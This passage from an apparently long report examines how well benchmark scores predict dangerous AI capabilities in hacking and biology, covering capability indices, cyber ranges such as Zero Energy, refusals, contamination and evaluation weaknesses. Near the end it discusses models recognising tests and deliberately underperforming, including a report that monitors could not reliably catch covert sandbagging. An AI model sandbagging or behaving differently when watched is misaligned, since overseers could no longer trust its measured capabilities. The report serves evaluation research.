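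Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Because models overlap on some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

The index differs from stacking mainly in having no outside target. A model gets a high capability score by doing well on benchmarks where other models score poorly, whether or not those benchmarks predict anything dangerous. Having no target also lets the index use every model with a few published scores, while stacking can use only models with a known target value.

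The drawback is that two models with the same capability get the same predicted score on every benchmark, from virology to hacking. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the results. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

Ho and colleagues compared the finished index with an outside measure, METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The R² was 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

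A high R² over a wide range of models is less useful for telling the best ones apart. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with each 0.2 increase in the capability index. The ten most capable models in the data were all within about 0.2 of each other, so a small error in the index could change which of them appears able to handle the longest tasks.

This check is nearly the same as stacking with one predictor and the time horizon as the target. An evaluator could combine the two methods by using the index as one base predictor alongside her specialised tests. If the index got nearly all the weight, the specialised tests would be adding little information about that target. She would need to exclude the target from the index's benchmarks.

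Ho and colleagues call the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability "over-simplified". In their results, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for biology could therefore look harmless on a general index.

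The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because almost every model scores near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Overestimating difficulty makes the formula predict too low a score for the next strong model, which is worse than predicting too high a score when the test measures a dangerous capability.

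### Do general results carry over to hacking?

The success of the general index is weak evidence about hacking, because the index contains almost no hacking tests. To address this, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the difficulties and slopes of all the tests together. It then held these fixed and re-estimated each model's capability from the cyber results alone. A model whose cyber index is higher than its general index is better at hacking than its other scores suggest.

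Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend in the cyber index since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A prediction of Mythos Preview's hacking ability based on its release date would have been too low.

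Predictions from the older hacking tests might also have missed the gap between the two models. Scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, and Mythos Preview had little room left to improve on Cybench or CyberGym. The gap became clear on newer tests where higher scores were still possible, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, the model has to write working attacks for 898 real flaws. A stacked score built on Cybench and CyberGym could have been accurate for years of earlier models and still have rated these two about equal.

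Some of the confusion came from mismatched snapshots. Several evaluators had tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

An index can also omit a first success. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI's index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published for this model, so Epoch AI had to leave out one of the most alarming results available.

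Even within cyber security, performance on one skill may predict another poorly. Most of the benchmarks in the cyber index measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI considered it unclear how much Mythos Preview had advanced there. Companies with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities, but they had also spent far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

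### Do they carry over to biology and chemistry?

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured what each model knows about the subject, how well the model resists misuse, and how harmful its output is once it complies.

The knowledge test had 3,773 multiple-choice questions, of which 304 were about specifically hazardous material and the rest about the science it builds on. Accuracy on the 304 ranked the models in almost the same order as accuracy on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Knowledge of ordinary science therefore seems to carry over well to questions about hazards. The evidence is mostly about chemistry, which supplied 265 of the 304 questions. It also covers answering questions, not doing laboratory work, and the Active Site trial showed how large the gap between the two can be.

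Biology and chemistry knowledge were less closely correlated with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.70 calculated from the published scores. The main outlier is Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked second in chemistry but ninth in biology. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.86.

Opus 4.8 may know more biology than its score implies. Jin and colleagues counted empty replies as wrong answers, and in their misuse tests 78.6% of this model's replies were empty, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them. They don't report how many replies to the knowledge questions were empty. If the filter blocked biology questions more often than chemistry questions, it would produce the same pattern of scores.

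To measure resistance to misuse, Jin and colleagues had an automated attacker press each model over five rounds in 298 scenarios, and another AI model graded the conversations from 0 to 100. To measure harmfulness, they asked 200 open questions and graded the answers of models that complied. The rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and harmfulness, and 0.33 between resistance and harmfulness. None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

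Twelve models are too few to tell whether the three measures are unrelated or only imperfectly related. The 95% interval for the correlation between knowledge and resistance runs from 0.02 to 0.88. Harmfulness scores also varied little, from 69.3 to 78.0, and different AI graders often disagreed about individual answers. With so narrow a range, that much grading noise would weaken a correlation even if the underlying qualities were closely related.

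Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equal in knowledge but 29.7 points apart in resistance. Filtering explains much of this gap. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of the exchanges, and the grading counted each empty response as a successful refusal. Its resistance score was 89.9 overall but 69.4 in the 76 scenarios where it always replied, about 9 points above DeepSeek-V3's overall score of 60.2. This comparison is rough because the filter let those 76 scenarios through, so they may be milder than the others.

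FUSE doesn't contradict the finding that two numbers summarise most benchmark scores, because resistance depends on a developer's choices about safeguards as well as on ability. There was a hint of this in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, where a suite labelled "Safety" had the weakest link to any other benchmark. Its highest correlation was only 0.62, with a coding test.

*PropensityBench* (2025) separates inclination from ability more directly. It gives models simulated tools for dangerous tasks and records whether they choose to use them. Because the tools supply the ability, even a model that knows little about hacking or virology can score badly. An evaluator could stack several such tests to predict another, but has little reason to expect scores on tests of hacking or virology knowledge to predict it.

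## Capabilities that no evaluation has tested

BenchPress can predict a model's missing score only on benchmarks that other models have taken. If no one has tested a model against a network that a security team is monitoring, a stacked score can't support a claim about how a model would perform there without an assumption from outside the data.

### Why a score may be missing

Sometimes a test exists but nobody has had time to run it on the new model. Predicting the missing score is interpolation if the new model's other scores lie within the range of the reference models' scores and their combination is similar to one seen in those models. A model with a strong written score and a weak hacking score may be within the range on each test, yet unlike any reference model if those two scores have always risen together. When the prediction is interpolation, the evaluator can test her method by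 hiding the known scores of models that resemble the new one and predicting them.

A new frontier model often scores higher than any of the reference models, so predicting its performance requires extrapolation. Suppose three reference models scored 20, 30 and 40 on a quick test and completed 10%, 20% and 30% of a cyber range. The new model scores 70 on the quick test. A straight line predicts that it will complete 60% of the range. A curve that follows the line up to a score of 40 and then flattens predicts 30%, and one that steepens could predict 100%. All three fit the reference results perfectly, so those results are no basis for choosing between the predictions.

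A trend can look stable and still fail to predict later models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. As with Meta's four models, leaving out one at a time did not predict how later models would perform. Both new models also succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how far their abilities extended beyond the range it had tested.

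Some capabilities have no test, so the target column is empty for every model. Developers sometimes use a proxy instead. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. That is a sensible reason to measure creativity, but the result is a score in computational biology, and connecting it to threats that nobody has thought of takes separate evidence or argument.

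### Two worlds with the same scores

A short proof shows why the data alone can't make this connection. Let X be the reference models' evaluation scores, y their target values and x the new model's scores. Stacking is a function of these three things, if we fix the random numbers that assign models to folds. It returns the weights w and the stacked score s:

(w, s) = f(X, y, x).

Let u be the new model's untested capability, for example its chance of breaking into a network that a security team is watching. Suppose u is 0 in world A and 0.9 in world B, and everything else is the same, including X, y and x. Then f returns the same weights and the same stacked score in both worlds, so nobody can tell from them which world is real.

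The proof assumes only that the calculation uses nothing outside the table, so it also applies to a plain average, BenchPress, a capability index and an expert who sees only the scores. Adding a thousand reference models would make no difference if nobody had measured u for any of them. More models do help with extrapolation, because some will eventually be as strong as the new one.

Real scores involve chance, so suppose that each possible table of scores has the same probability in both worlds. A regulator wants a rule for declaring that a model lacks the capability, and accepts a wrong declaration at most 5% of the time in world B. The rule will make that declaration equally often in world A, so it will clear a harmless model at most 5% of the time. The regulator could do just as well by clearing one model in twenty at random, without using the scores.

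The scores are equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between them. The worlds need not be equally likely, though. A model this good at hacking may well be able to cope with a security team, which would make world A far-fetched. Any reason to prefer world B has to come from knowledge of how capabilities relate to each other.

### What an assumed correlation adds

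Suppose we know, from somewhere, that a tested capability T and an untested capability U each have a correlation of 0.8 with a general capability index I. If all three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can write

T = 0.8 I + 0.6 e

U = 0.8 I + 0.6 f.

Here e and f are the parts of T and U that the index does not explain. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with I. The correlation between T and U is then

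0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × corr(e, f) = 0.64 + 0.36 × corr(e, f).

Since corr(e, f) can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation between T and U can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. This is the same bound as for a proxy target and real danger, with both known correlations set to 0.8.

At the bottom of that range, knowing T reduces the typical error in predicting U by only 4%, compared with guessing the average. If e and f are unrelated, the correlation between T and U is 0.64 and the reduction is 23%. The correlation between e and f could also be negative, for instance if developers with limited budgets train some models mainly for coding and others mainly for biology.

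If T and U each have a correlation of c with the index, the lowest possible correlation between them is 2c² − 1, so c must be at least about 0.95 to guarantee a correlation of 0.8. Published correlations between benchmarks are often lower than 0.95. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.56 in one study and 0.73 in another. If test 2 has a correlation of 0.73 with both test 1 and test 3, the correlation between tests 1 and 3 could be as low as 0.07.

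Correlations also shrink when the models are similar, as this year's frontier models are. Suppose T and U have a correlation of 0.8 across models of all strengths, with the same scatter in U at every level of T. Among models whose T scores are only a third as spread out, the correlation is about 0.41.

The 0.8 correlation between U and the index is an assumption, because measuring it would require a test of U.

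### Do capabilities move together?

An engineer who trains models could fairly object that almost anything is possible in an imaginary world, whereas real models that get better at programming also get better at mathematics, biology and hacking. A dangerous task also combines ordinary skills, most of which someone can test. On this view, the useful question is how far these patterns extend, since an evaluator who refused to rely on them could say nothing about a task until a model had done it.

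Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes recent capability gains as in line with long-term trends. As an example, it cites security researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The forecast was about right, but it extrapolated from a long record of scores on that test. It is good evidence that trends on established tests can continue, and much weaker evidence about tasks with no record.

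To carry a claim over to an untested capability, the engineer needs capabilities to share a low-dimensional structure, meaning that a few underlying numbers determine nearly all of a model's abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the two extremes formally. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others. In the other, a single general factor g accounts for everything the tests have in common, so that each result is

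result = λg + ε,

where the loading λ is how strongly the result depends on g, and ε is specific to that item.

Good evidence supports something close to the second extreme. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. If an untested capability also shared 75% of its variance with this factor, it would correlate at 0.87 with the factor and at least 0.5 with a typical tested benchmark.

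That condition is doubtful, though, because people chose those ten benchmarks as standard measures of intelligence and practical ability. The paper treats their agreement partly as a limitation, since many of them measure the same thing. Other analyses find more than one factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad abilities such as "reasoning" and "language understanding" into several skills that behave differently, including understanding long documents. An untested dangerous capability might depend heavily on one of these skills, or on something that none of the benchmarks cover.

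Even a perfect single factor would mostly rank models, while a danger threshold concerns a level of performance. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-5 should score 96% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, but only 6% if the difficulty is 4. Estimating the difficulty requires scores from at least a few models, so for a capability with no test, the index could correctly rank GPT-5 above GPT-4o without showing whether GPT-5 succeeds almost always or almost never.

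Experts can estimate how hard an untested task is, but their estimates may not match how hard it is for models. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges on real software and devices, groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, Elite, so the predictions contained some information, but they ranked the other three groups incorrectly for both models.

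A particular model can also depart from the shared structure. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with models that only their developers can run. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, the downloadable GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. An evaluator who used only the narrow tasks would have overrated it. The institute regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber tests.

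Biology may offer another example. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, yet two experts in pandemic science who used a version without the usual safeguards judged it weak at devising novel biological threats. According to the system card, as quoted by Turner, the model struggled to combine known concepts creatively. The experts kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so more skilful prompting might have revealed more capability.

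### Skills that a dangerous task requires

The engineer's other assumption, that a dangerous task needs skills somebody can test, doesn't involve correlations. If every way of causing a harm requires a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill can't cause the harm alone. When an attack succeeds only if every one of its steps succeeds,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ the smallest P(step succeeds).

A model that succeeds at one indispensable step of an attack 2% of the time can complete the whole attack at most 2% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. This limit is stronger support than any correlation provides, and it rules out world B as long as the step is indispensable and the 2% figure is right.

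A model may pass a test of every component and still fail at the whole, because small weaknesses accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets one try at each, and failures are independent. With a 94% success rate per step, it completes the attack 14% of the time. With 99%, it completes the attack 72% of the time, and with 99.9%, 97% of the time. A short test can't distinguish models with these three success rates if they all score close to 100% on it. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real models can often retry a failed step. But AISI likewise notes that its expert-level hacking tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

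A stacked score represents necessary skills poorly, because a weighted average lets strength in one skill make up for the absence of another. A model that scores 100%, 100% and 0% on three indispensable skills averages 67% with equal weights, but it can't do the task. If the next model scores 50% on the third skill, the average rises to 83%, and the model may succeed at the task half the time. An evaluator who relies on necessary skills should look at the lowest score on its own instead of averaging it with the others.

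The historical record is consistent with some skills being necessary, but it does not show that they are. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73% of them, was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. Models acquired the separate skills before they could complete the long attack, as one would expect if the attack required them. But nearly every capability improved over that year, so the skills could have come first even if none was necessary.

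Proving that a skill is necessary is difficult because an attacker may find another route. Suppose evaluators know of two routes to a harm, and the model's weakest steps on them have success rates of 2% and 3%. Its chance of success by either route is at most 5%. But a third route that nobody has considered could succeed at any rate up to 100%, so the 5% limit may not hold. The user may also have the skill that the model lacks. A model that can't handle cell cultures may be enough for a user who can, and a model that can't plan a long attack may be enough for a criminal group that plans its own.

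AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, shows how this could happen. Its task is to attack an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview eventually completed it. The Decoder reports that in earlier tests GPT-5.5 and Mythos both got stuck on the ordinary computer network that comes before the control system. Those attempts therefore did not test whether the models could sabotage the control system itself. An attacker who already had access to the control system, such as a disgruntled employee, would not need the skill the models lacked.

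A model can reach some danger thresholds in more than one way. It can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cyber security either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra Critical, although Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The main public evidence from outside OpenAI concerns the second route. Someone who considered only the first might have been reassured by the model's results on FrontierCyber, where it solved no Elite challenge.

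### Zero Energy

That evidence comes from a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately weak path, so a model has to find its own way through.

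AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the runs were independent, 11 successes out of 11 would put GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the range above 76%, with 95% confidence.

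Irregular had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several other evaluations:

| Evaluation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (short tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (short tasks) | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real systems) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
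| Zero Energy | no attempt solved | 11 of 11 completed runs |

A plain average of the three short tests rises from 77% to 84%. Nobody could have inferred from that seven-point rise a change from certain failure to near-certain success.

Fitting weights would not have helped. Suppose AISI had first run Zero Energy on 24 older models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July 2026, failed every time, so the weaker models before it would probably have failed too. If all 24 did, the target column would contain only zeros, as it did for full takeover of the Hack The Box machines in Meta's tests, and any weights would fit it perfectly. Even a conformal interval would have zero width. Cross-validation would show no error, and the stacked score for GPT-6 Astra would be 0%.

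Results on the harder tests gave some warning. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on CyScenarioBench was more than double its predecessor's, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Before release, its results in OpenAI's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Anyone who saw these results had good reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to do much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a new range. But nobody knew what CyScenarioBench score corresponded to solving Zero Energy, because no model had solved it. AISI had more relevant data than almost anyone, yet its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Thesis9 adds that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year.

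A necessary-skill argument would have worked better for the older model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported clear weaknesses against hardened targets and in orchestration (coordinating the parts of an attack), and worse performance on tasks that required staying coherent over a long period. Zero Energy plausibly requires all of these skills, so an evaluator could have predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail. Once GPT-6 Astra improved on long attacks, the evaluator could no longer have used this argument to rule out success, but would still have had no basis in it for predicting 11 successes out of 11.

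The evaluator might also have missed one of the skills involved. According to AISI, both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The earlier ranges had planted routes, so a model could solve them without working this way, and its success did not directly test the skill.

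The change in underlying ability may have been less sudden than the change in results. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, so with a limit of 24 hours it would have failed at least half of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, within that limit. A smooth trend in speed and reliability, of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes, can therefore produce an abrupt change in a pass-or-fail result, but knowing this doesn't help an evaluator predict when the result will change.

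Running the test settled the matter, at a median cost of $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But important capabilities remain untested. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so the runs do not show whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. Solving Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 therefore does not show whether an alert team would have caught GPT-6.2 Astra within the hour or never noticed it.

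## Errors that all the evaluations share

A stacked score can be wrong even about a capability that several evaluations test directly. If refusals, weak prompting or deliberate underperformance lower a model's scores on all of them, every base prediction will be too low, and changing the stacking weights will not help.

### What a weighted average cannot remove

Suppose five evaluations would have given the predictions p₁ to p₅, but a shared error makes each of them too low by b. The stacked score is then

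w₁(p₁ − b) + … + w₅(p₅ − b) = (w₁p₁ + … + w₅p₅) − b,

because the weights sum to one. It is too low by b whatever the weights are.

Usually only part of the error is shared, and the floor under a plain average of correlated predictions then applies to any other weights too. Say each prediction's error has a standard deviation of 10 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.6. We can split each error into a part S that all the predictions share, with a variance of 60, and a part of its own with a variance of 40. The variance of the stacked score's error is

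60 + 40 × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

With ten predictions, equal weights minimize the expected squared error at 60 + 4 = 64, so the typical error is 8. Adding more predictions can't bring the typical error below √60, or about 7.7.

In principle, weighting can cancel a shared error that affects some tests more than others. If S enters one prediction once and another twice, then doubling the first and subtracting the second removes S. But this also magnifies the errors the tests don't share, so the result has a typical error of 14, compared with 10 for the first prediction alone. It also requires a negative weight, which the usual constraints forbid.

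GPT-6 Astra's four laboratory tests show what non-negative weights can do. Counting refusals as correct raises the four scores by 4.0, 7.3, 15.0 and 26.7 points. If we treat the scores as predictions on a common scale, the adjustment raises their plain average by 13.3 points. Other weights could make the effect as small as 4.0 points or as large as 26.7, but could not eliminate it. (The true shortfall is probably smaller, since the model would not have got every refused question right.)

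### Why cross-validation misses it

Cross-validation can correct a shared error if the error is the same in every model and does not affect the target. Suppose refusals lower each reference model's score on every quick test by 10 points, and that without refusals its scores would equal its target. The fitted lines are then target = score + 10, which corrects the error exactly.

Now suppose a new model refuses more questions, which lowers its score on each test from 70 to 45. Every line then predicts 55, so the stacked score is also 55, although the true target is 70. The cross-validated error is still zero because it only measures how well the method predicted the reference models. A conformal interval would not widen either, for the same reason.

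If the error also affects the target, even running the target test won't reveal it. Suppose refusals lower every model's score by 10 points on both the quick tests and the target. The lines are now target = score. A new model that could reach 70 gets a stacked score of 60, and then scores 60 on the target test. The prediction looks perfect, but someone who removed the refusals would have a model that scores 70.

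### Weak elicitation

Before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI measured how much the model's scores could rise with more effort. Anyone can download this model and train it further, so OpenAI had to consider what an attacker might turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

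Retraining produced large gains in biology. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Some of the gains across the biology tests came from removing refusals and some from greater ability, including better use of a web browser. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although part of the training targeted that skill.

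The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Giving up, rather than the safety training Meta suspected, may also be why the model described how to solve some Cybench problems but didn't solve them.

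A stacked score based on the released model would therefore have understated its biology capability much more than its hacking capability. Even the retrained versions may not show the most an attacker could get. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data were limited and their tools basic, and that an attacker might add back knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field even after this training. This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, but the conclusion holds only if no attacker does much better than OpenAI did.

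Stronger elicitation can also make the rows of the data table less comparable. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models it used for comparison, and Wallace and colleagues say that their results therefore underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. If an evaluator entered the retrained gpt-oss beside them, the table would mix differences in ability with differences in elicitation effort. The evaluator needs to put similar effort into every reference model, which is expensive for a table of 24.

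OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes testing at maximum reasoning effort as a way "to get an upper bound of capabilities", while the company calls GPT-6 Astra's results a lower bound. Both descriptions can be right, because the maximum setting should give the best result of any setting users can choose, but better prompts, better tools or further training could still improve on that result.

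### Refusals and safeguards during testing

Refusals of requests to help evade DNA-order screening varied widely between the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's results include a "railfree" configuration, which had no external filters and had not learned to refuse:

| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| First variant with biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
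| Updated variant with biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three configurations with production safeguards | 100% |

The railfree model scored 69.8%. The configurations that refused every question score 0% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong and 100% if she counts them as correct. If she leaves refusals out, as SecureBio does in its knowledge tests, no questions remain to score.

The choice also matters in less extreme cases. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, or 38 correct answers, and its adjusted score of 90% implies that 16 refusals were counted as correct. Leaving out the refused questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. That is above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but it assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may have been more hazardous or harder. Counting refusals as correct lets a model gain points by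 refusing questions it would have got wrong. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, argues that the few large improvements in biology are probably artefacts of this adjustment.

Safeguards matter less on some tests. On the virology troubleshooting test, all four pre-release variants that SecureBio tested scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refusals. Bowen and colleagues found a similar contrast in older models, which hardly ever refused multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. When the team turned the questions into open requests and kept 39 that a classifier marked as unsafe, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied only 10% to 15% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore avoid many refusals, but they measure what a model knows rather than what it can do over a long task.

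Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some not. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless or borderline prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later. SecureBio attributes the increase to the filters around the model. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers could have mistaken the increase for an improvement in the model's biology capability.

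Testing non-refusing versions of both the new model and the reference models would remove most of the error from refusals, but outside evaluators often can't get such a version of a commercial model. Bowen and colleagues note that one may not exist if the developer trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. The developer then has to make one and protect it from theft.

A version of a model without refusals does not necessarily score higher. OpenAI gave three new tests of biological prediction to both GPT-6 Astra and a "helpful-only" version. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached an indicative threshold on any of them. Refusals evidently did not keep these scores low, but weak elicitation still could have.

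### Training on the test

Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material in training, usually raises scores. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the public questions and answers of nine tests from HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks. One of these models beat the best score on the public leaderboard on all nine tests, although it had only 69 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than any frontier model. It scored 0% on a tenth test that was not in its training data.

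The model averaged 93% on the nine tests, while a model that had matched the leader on every test would have averaged 74%. A stacked score fitted to uncontaminated models would presumably have predicted an excellent result on the tenth test, whatever its weights. Hasan and colleagues deliberately built this worst case. Ordinary contamination is much milder, but it can affect many public tests at once.

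For a safety decision, contamination of the reference models may be the bigger problem. Suppose memorised answers added 10 points to each reference model's test scores but nothing to its target. The fitted lines would then subtract 10 points from the new model's scores. If the new model has not seen the questions, its scores were already accurate, so the stacked score understates what it can do.

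OpenAI found direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra relied on memory in ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to build a working attack on the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. But memory doesn't account for all of its ability, because in the version built from newer flaws, it discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

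Hasan and colleagues recommend adding private or regularly changing tests to the public ones. Private questions greatly reduce contamination, but they do not reduce refusals. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific wrote the tacit-knowledge test and never published it, yet refusals affected GPT-6 Astra's score more on that test than on any other. Private tests can also leak clues. In a protein-binding test with private data, some early checkpoints inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a software setting. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly for this reason.

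### Models that recognise a test

Models often recognise that they are being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do this and how easy each benchmark is to recognise. The second measure would help in choosing which benchmarks to include as columns of a data table. If a model behaves differently whenever it notices a test, five easily recognised tests could all share the resulting error.

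OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort the rate was 50.6%. These were tests of deception and sabotage, so the rates may differ in tests of virology or hacking. The rates also exclude any awareness that the model does not put into words.

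A model can recognise a test without its score being wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to reasoning in which a model takes a request for a test of its capabilities, so this kind of awareness could reduce refusals and raise a capability score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that six ways of measuring awareness in open models barely agree with each other. A single rate of awareness is therefore a poor basis for correcting a stacked score.

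Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be more serious. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence that they can sandbag, but not that they tend to. After further tests of whether its monitors noticed, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also examines potential sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations.

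If a new model sandbagged on every evaluation and each base prediction fell by 16 points, the stacked score would also fall by 16 points. Removing refusals would not fix this, because a model can give a wrong answer without refusing. Retraining like OpenAI's on gpt-oss might help, since it rewards the model for doing well, but Wallace and colleagues did not test whether it counters sandbagging.

### Publishing the weights

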